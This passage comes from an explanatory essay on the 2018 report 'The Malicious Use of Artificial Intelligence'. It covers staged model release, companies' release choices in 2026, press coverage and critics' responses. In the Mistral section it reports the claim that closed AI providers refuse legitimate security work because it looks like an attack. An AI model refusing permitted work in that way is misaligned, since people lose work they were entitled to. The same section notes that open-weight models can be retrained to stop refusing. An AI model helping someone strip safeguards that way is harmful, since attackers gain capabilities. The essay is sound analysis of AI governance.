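*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the release "sparked debate". Hwang had made the most serious objection ten months earlier. If nobody outside OpenAI and its chosen partners could run the full model, other researchers had to take the company's word for how good and how dangerous it was. OpenAI could reply that it had withheld the full model but had not kept it secret. Policymakers knew that the model existed and could read samples of its writing, and anyone could try the smallest version. That answers Hwang's worry about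 governments being uninformed, but it does not give independent researchers a way to check the claim of danger on which the decision was based.

OpenAI chose the partners who could check it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the possibility that outside testers would fear losing their early access if they published unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access.

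OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during the staged release of GPT-2, and gave this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions, along with the benefits it had seen and what it had learned from its partners. The finding is hard to interpret without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released every version at once. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. The staged release did at least show that a company could delay publishing a model for months and still publish it in the end.

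Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased material secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights (the model's parameters). Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

### Release practice in 2026

By late 2026 companies were making opposite choices about much more capable models. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 report and now chief executive of Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (WORLD, 2026) reports that the pause will last until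 Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights, so it already practises a form of central access licensing. In 2018, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" asked how well a provider could recognise malicious use. Anthropic evidently thinks it cannot yet do this well enough for its newest models.

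They had also asked how the field would adopt such habits without regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies partly on competition for staff. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but does not think it is enough, and he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, among other things.

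The French company Mistral also released its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in stages, publishing the weights in October. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a hosted preview and about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights then went up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2, which was less than a six-hundredth of the size.

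Mistral argues that open weights help defenders. It told Franzen that closed providers may refuse legitimate security work because it looks like an attack, and that a security team with its own copy of a model does not depend on another company's changing rules. The 2018 report made the same point about security testers, though Mistral also has a product to sell. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest figure it measured for any open model. But a user who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Mistral also cannot recall downloaded copies, whereas Anthropic can tighten its filters or close an account after a release.

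Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December, the day after Amodei's announcement. Amazon (2026) explains that customers had said open weights "put them in control of their AI". Millward (2026) notes in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download Ergo, run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

How much Anthropic's restraint achieves depends on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, a question also raised about central access in 2018. On software tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo scored 65.4 per cent, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 40.8. For ordinary programming, then, anyone can now download a better model than the best Opus of a generation ago. These tests measure useful work rather than hacking, although much of the skill is the same.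 The gap is far wider on Amazon's longest tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. An attacker who needs a model to work alone through a long operation cannot yet download one as good as those Anthropic sells, let alone those it is holding back.

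## How the press and researchers received the report

Reporters in February 2018 wrote mostly about attacks and far less about the openness proposals that Brundage later discussed in interviews. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, hundreds of outlets covered it, among them Reuters, The Verge, the BBC and the New York Times.

### The news stories

Most headlines warned of hackers or of danger in general. The BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* opens with drones turned into missiles, fake videos and automated hacking. Reuters began its wire story with hacking, driverless-car crashes and weaponised drones, and the Oman Observer printed it as *Artificial intelligence prone to misuse by hackers* (2018). DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) opens with almost the same sentence, so readers in several countries got one agency's summary. The most alarming headline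 was ITPro's *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences*.

None of these headlines mentions governments spying on their own citizens, although political security is one of the report's three domains. Reuters covered the subject later in its article, quoting the authors on dictators who could find likely opponents and "put them in prison before they act". The BBC included it only in a statement from Brundage.

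Avin told the BBC that hackers could use technology like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to find patterns in data and new weaknesses in code. He also said someone could buy a drone and train it to recognise one person's face. The BBC introduced these as ways AI could turn "rogue", an unfortunate word because in each case the machine does exactly what a criminal wants. Avin's lecture slides, dated about a week later, separated misuse from accidents.

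Some outlets reported firmer recommendations than the report made. The BBC wrote that governments "must consider new laws", and Reuters listed "regulating AI as a dual-use military/commercial technology" among the recommendations. Neither is among the report's four recommendations, which call for policymakers to work with researchers and for researchers to keep misuse in mind. The idea may have come from Ó hÉigeartaigh's press statement, which mentioned laws and international regulations and which the BBC quoted at length. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, made the opposite complaint in *Artificial intelligence, a curse or a blessing?*, writing that the authors offered no specific prevention measures. That is fair to the recommendations, but the full text discusses specific measures such as red teaming and licensed access to models.

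The University of Cambridge press office influenced much of the coverage. Its phrase "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists" appears in the BBC story, and CORDIS lists the same three groups in a different order. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gives the forecast period as five to ten years, the longer span in Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement. Gizmodo's writer also added commentary, describing some of the warnings as familiar after Russia's use of social media in the 2016 US election and responding sceptically to the proposed "culture of responsibility" among developers with "good luck with that".

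Cade Metz of The New York Times (2018) called the report "among the first efforts to tackle the issue head-on". India's Business Standard reprinted his story as *Why AI getting cheaper is good as well as bad news*. The story begins with the self-flying Skydio drone that Brundage later mentioned to Y Combinator. The drone cost $2,499 and was a good illustration of the report's argument about cost, because Skydio had built it from ordinary cameras, free software and cheap chips. Metz asked how hard it would be to make a dangerous version.

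Paul Scharre, a co-author who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the US Defense Department, was less interested in drones. He told Metz that they had "captured the imagination", but that he found it harder to foresee the effects of the less tangible ways AI was entering people's lives. Metz also quoted a sceptic, Alex Dalyac of the computer-vision company Tractable. Dalyac accepted that people would soon be unable to tell fake audio and video from real recordings, but he expected detection software to win in the end. Scharre said only that both fakery and detection would advance.

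When the report came out, Metz summarized its advice as a rule that researchers should not share their work widely until they understand its risks. Brundage and his colleagues had raised this as a question, and Reuters reported it as one. "We ultimately ended up with a lot more questions than answers," Brundage told the agency.

Two technology magazines paid more attention to the people who build AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Simonite (2018) wrote in Wired of the "heavy moral burdens" that came with their work, though he also called the list of misuses "sometimes lurid". Vice began with the recommendation that researchers take dual use seriously and tied it to deepfakes, whose makers had adapted TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning library. Its reporter was one of the few to mention central access licensing, but left out the drawbacks. The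 article also quoted the authors' forecast that attackers could do much more harm if open access continued for another five years. It described the Oxford workshop as a meeting of the 26 authors about "superhuman" AI, though most attendees did not become authors and much of the report is about systems that are worse than people but cheaper.

### Two columns in the Observer

On 25 February the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, published two columns that discussed the report. John Naughton (2018) welcomed it in *Don't worry about AI going bad*, which The Guardian (2018) carried online, writing that it "fills a serious gap in our thinking". He thought that speculation about far-off superintelligence drew attention away from the weaker AI that a handful of corporations already controlled. He wanted people to ask what would happen when that AI reached users "even worse than the folks who run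 the big tech corporations". He placed the report alongside the work of AI Now, an institute at New York University that studies the social effects of AI.

That pairing is a little awkward, because Naughton mainly criticised corporate power, while Brundage and his colleagues wrote about deliberate harm and set aside most side effects of lawful business. They even saw large companies as part of the defence. BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over 'malicious use' of AI tech* quotes them as writing that such companies "have lots of incentives to make sure that AI is safe and beneficial". Naughton would probably have found more to agree with at the Oxford workshop, where some participants feared concentrated power most.

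Kenan Malik was more critical. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he compared the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk to belief in the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, but granted that this report was different because it dealt with technology that existed or soon would. He concluded that AI threatened people with "sharper forms" of problems they already had. This describes the expansion of existing threats well enough, but leaves out the new ones the authors predicted, such as attacks that exploit the peculiar mistakes of machine-learning systems.

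Malik then argued that false stories spread because society had fragmented and people accepted whatever suited their view of the world. People had been doctoring photographs with Photoshop for nearly thirty years, and in his view the public had become more sceptical and better at spotting fakes. The authors were also unsure how far political bots changed anyone's opinion, and the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 support Malik's view, since few people read the AI-written comments. But his argument does not address one of the authors' main worries, that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The scepticism that Malik counts as protection would make this easier.

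Malik was also unimpressed by the scenario in which a robot kills a finance minister. Officials who let explosives into a ministry have a security problem, he wrote, and a human bomber could exploit it as easily as a robot. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" partly supports his point by naming control of explosives as one of the better defences. But a human bomber has to be willing to die and leaves a body that investigators can identify, whereas they can trace the robot only as far as a shop.

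Malik added that the authorities had spent two decades worrying about high-tech terrorism, such as "dirty bombs", while terrorists drove cars into crowds. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers will take up a technology merely because it exists, and co-author Bobby Filar explained the absence of AI from cyberattacks in much the same way. However, the dirty bomb is a poor comparison for a drone, because radioactive material is hard to get, whereas anyone with $2,499 could order the drone that Metz described. The report's forecast depends on high technology becoming cheap enough for attackers to choose it over a car.

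Malik's last objection was to the proposed remedies. He feared that people would accept more state surveillance in exchange for safe AI, or agree to confine some research to "a select few individuals and institutions", and he thought this might produce a dystopia of its own. The authors did raise the idea of sharing some work only among trusted organisations. Malik presented it as a suggestion, but they had offered it as an option to study and listed several of its drawbacks. On surveillance, he and the authors were closer than his column implies, because they counted the surveillance of citizens among the threats. Vice mentions that they also considered monitoring the use of AI resources. That could mean watching large computing facilities rather than citizens, but Malik was right that somebody would have to set the limit.

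### Probability and impact

*What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), an unsigned blog post published the day after the release, raised the more technical objection that the report has no proper concept of risk. Security professionals treat risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its impact. An attack that has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year and would cost £100 million has an expected cost of £1 million, the same as a £2 million fraud with an even chance of succeeding. An organisation can use such figures to decide what to defend first. According to the blogger, the report relies instead on the word "plausible" and hardly defines it.

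The criticism is largely correct. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" explains why attacks should become cheaper and more common, but does not rank its scenarios by likelihood or damage. This is partly excusable, because there were no publicly documented AI-based attacks from which to estimate a rate, and attackers change their methods when defences change. Rough ranges would still have helped. Dozens of specialists had met for a day and could have discussed estimates, and Brundage was willing to give a numerical forecast about a video game two months later.

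Other parts of the post are weaker. The blogger suspects a bid for money because three of the four recommendations would give more priority to AI-related research. None of the four includes a request for funds, although the report then lists subjects for further study. The blogger also thinks such reports make sense only if they involve the organisations that develop the technology, but OpenAI helped write this one, and staff of other AI developers attended the workshop.

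In the column, Malik took the passage on openness as a threat to free inquiry. The blogger welcomed the same passage as an admission by groups that usually favour openness, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that publishing everything by default also helps "bad guys and rogue governments".

### Security specialists

Few machine-learning researchers who did not work on the report are on record with detailed criticism of it. Security specialists commented more, and Kevin Townsend collected many of their comments in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, published by SecurityWeek in March 2018. Most of these specialists were executives at companies that sell security products, some of which use AI, so they had a commercial interest in the view that good defences could cope.

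Thomas Dullien, a mathematician at Google, disputed the report's recommendation about dual use. He wrote on Twitter that nobody can tell in advance whether research is dual-use, and that a researcher can usually choose only between "useful" and "useless" work. This is a serious objection to asking scientists to pick harmless projects, but a weaker one to pre-publication risk assessment, which happens after the work is finished and people know what it can do.

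In his article, Townsend argued against limits on research, using the example of a Stanford algorithm that guessed from photographs whether someone was gay. The researchers reported 91 per cent accuracy for men when the algorithm had five pictures of each, while human judges managed 61 per cent. Joshua Saxe, chief data scientist at the security company Sophos, noted that critics saw a tool for regimes that persecute gay people, but that nobody heard the criticism before the release. Saxe's remark suggests a review before publication instead, which would at least have let the researchers hear the objection in time.

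Saxe also noted that the report did not discuss de-anonymisation, in which software works out whose records are in a data set after someone has removed the names. This was a substantial omission because many privacy rules rely on anonymous data, and the topic would have fitted easily into the argument that AI makes it cheaper to exploit personal information.

Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of McAfee, wanted more effort to go into understanding what attackers could do with AI and less into holding back progress. Chris Roberts of the security company Acalvio had no faith in the report's first recommendation. "God help us if policy makers get involved," he told Townsend, and said they were about five years behind. The authors shared some of his concern about ill-informed rules, but concluded that researchers should help officials understand the technology.

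Several specialists doubted that much would change. Andy Patel of F-Secure pointed out that people were already flooding public debate without machine learning. In 2017, someone sent the US communications regulator millions of automatically generated comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Patel expected defenders to have the same automated tools for finding software flaws as attackers, so that "things will probably look the same as they do now." His prediction assumes that defenders fix flaws as quickly as attackers exploit them, which depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

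The strongest criticism came from Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of High-Tech Bridge, who told Gizmodo that the report overstated the risks. He said that machine learning was merely an "auxiliary accelerator" for criminals, who succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. He foresaw no substantial AI risks in the digital domain for at least five years, partly because malicious hackers could not afford the long investment that AI requires. Gizmodo's writer called this "a bit pie-in-the-sky". Kolochenko's point about basic security agrees with Filar's observation. His point about money holds only if criminals must develop the technology themselves, whereas the report argues for caution about publishing because they may be able to use technology that others have paid to develop.

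Hyrum Anderson, one of the report's authors, told Townsend that security companies knew people could evade their machine-learning products, but that fewer had considered how someone might turn those products against their owners. An attacker might, for example, trigger so many false alarms that the human analyst could not keep up. At Endgame, where Anderson worked, staff limited what a model could do on a customer's machine, checked the data it learned from, and searched the model for weaknesses before and after release.

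### Praise and influence

The best-known list of the report's admirers comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, some of whose researchers had co-written the report. The list includes Rory Stewart, then a justice minister in the UK government; Major General Mick Ryan, commander of the Australian Defence College; and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich's support is notable because so few machine-learning researchers responded in public. The centre does not quote any of the three, so it is unclear whether they agreed with the forecasts or only praised the report for raising the subject.

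In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK*. Its chapter on risks begins by naming "the potential criminal misuse of artificial intelligence and data" as a serious issue, along with legal liability and autonomous weapons. The committee may not have got this concern from Brundage and his colleagues. It had taken evidence from many witnesses, and its footnotes show that its staff were already checking references in early February, before *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out.

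Haydn Belfield, a co-author at the Cambridge centre, counts the Lords report as a sign of influence. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in September 2019, he writes that the Lords report featured the 2018 report. He adds that he and his colleagues had since advised several governments, companies and civil society groups, and had run workshops with the Alan Turing Institute on "epistemic security", roughly the protection of a society's ability to tell what is true. Belfield is describing his own group's work, and he names none of the governments or companies.

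Belfield also lists events that the authors may have had little to do with. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had called for peer reviewers to consider the impact of research, and Google's military Project Maven had caused a controversy over autonomous weapons. He attributes some of the interest in the subject to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The GPT-2 decision has a clearer connection to the report, because OpenAI staff had co-written it and Brundage had joined the company.

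Belfield's examples of physical danger are less convincing. One is the Venezuelan government's claim that someone tried to assassinate its leader with a drone, which he thinks was most likely propaganda. The other is the drone at Gatwick airport that British police failed for days to deal with. This supports the report's claim that drones are hard to stop, but Belfield describes the drone as remote-controlled, so it is not evidence that attackers were using AI.

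Governments have since taken up much of the same subject. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes a 2026 assessment, backed by more than 30 countries, that found growing concern about deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Deepfakes and cyberattacks were central to the 2018 report's forecasts, but it discussed biology mainly as a field with experience of handling dangerous research. The overlap does not prove that the 2018 report influenced the later assessment.
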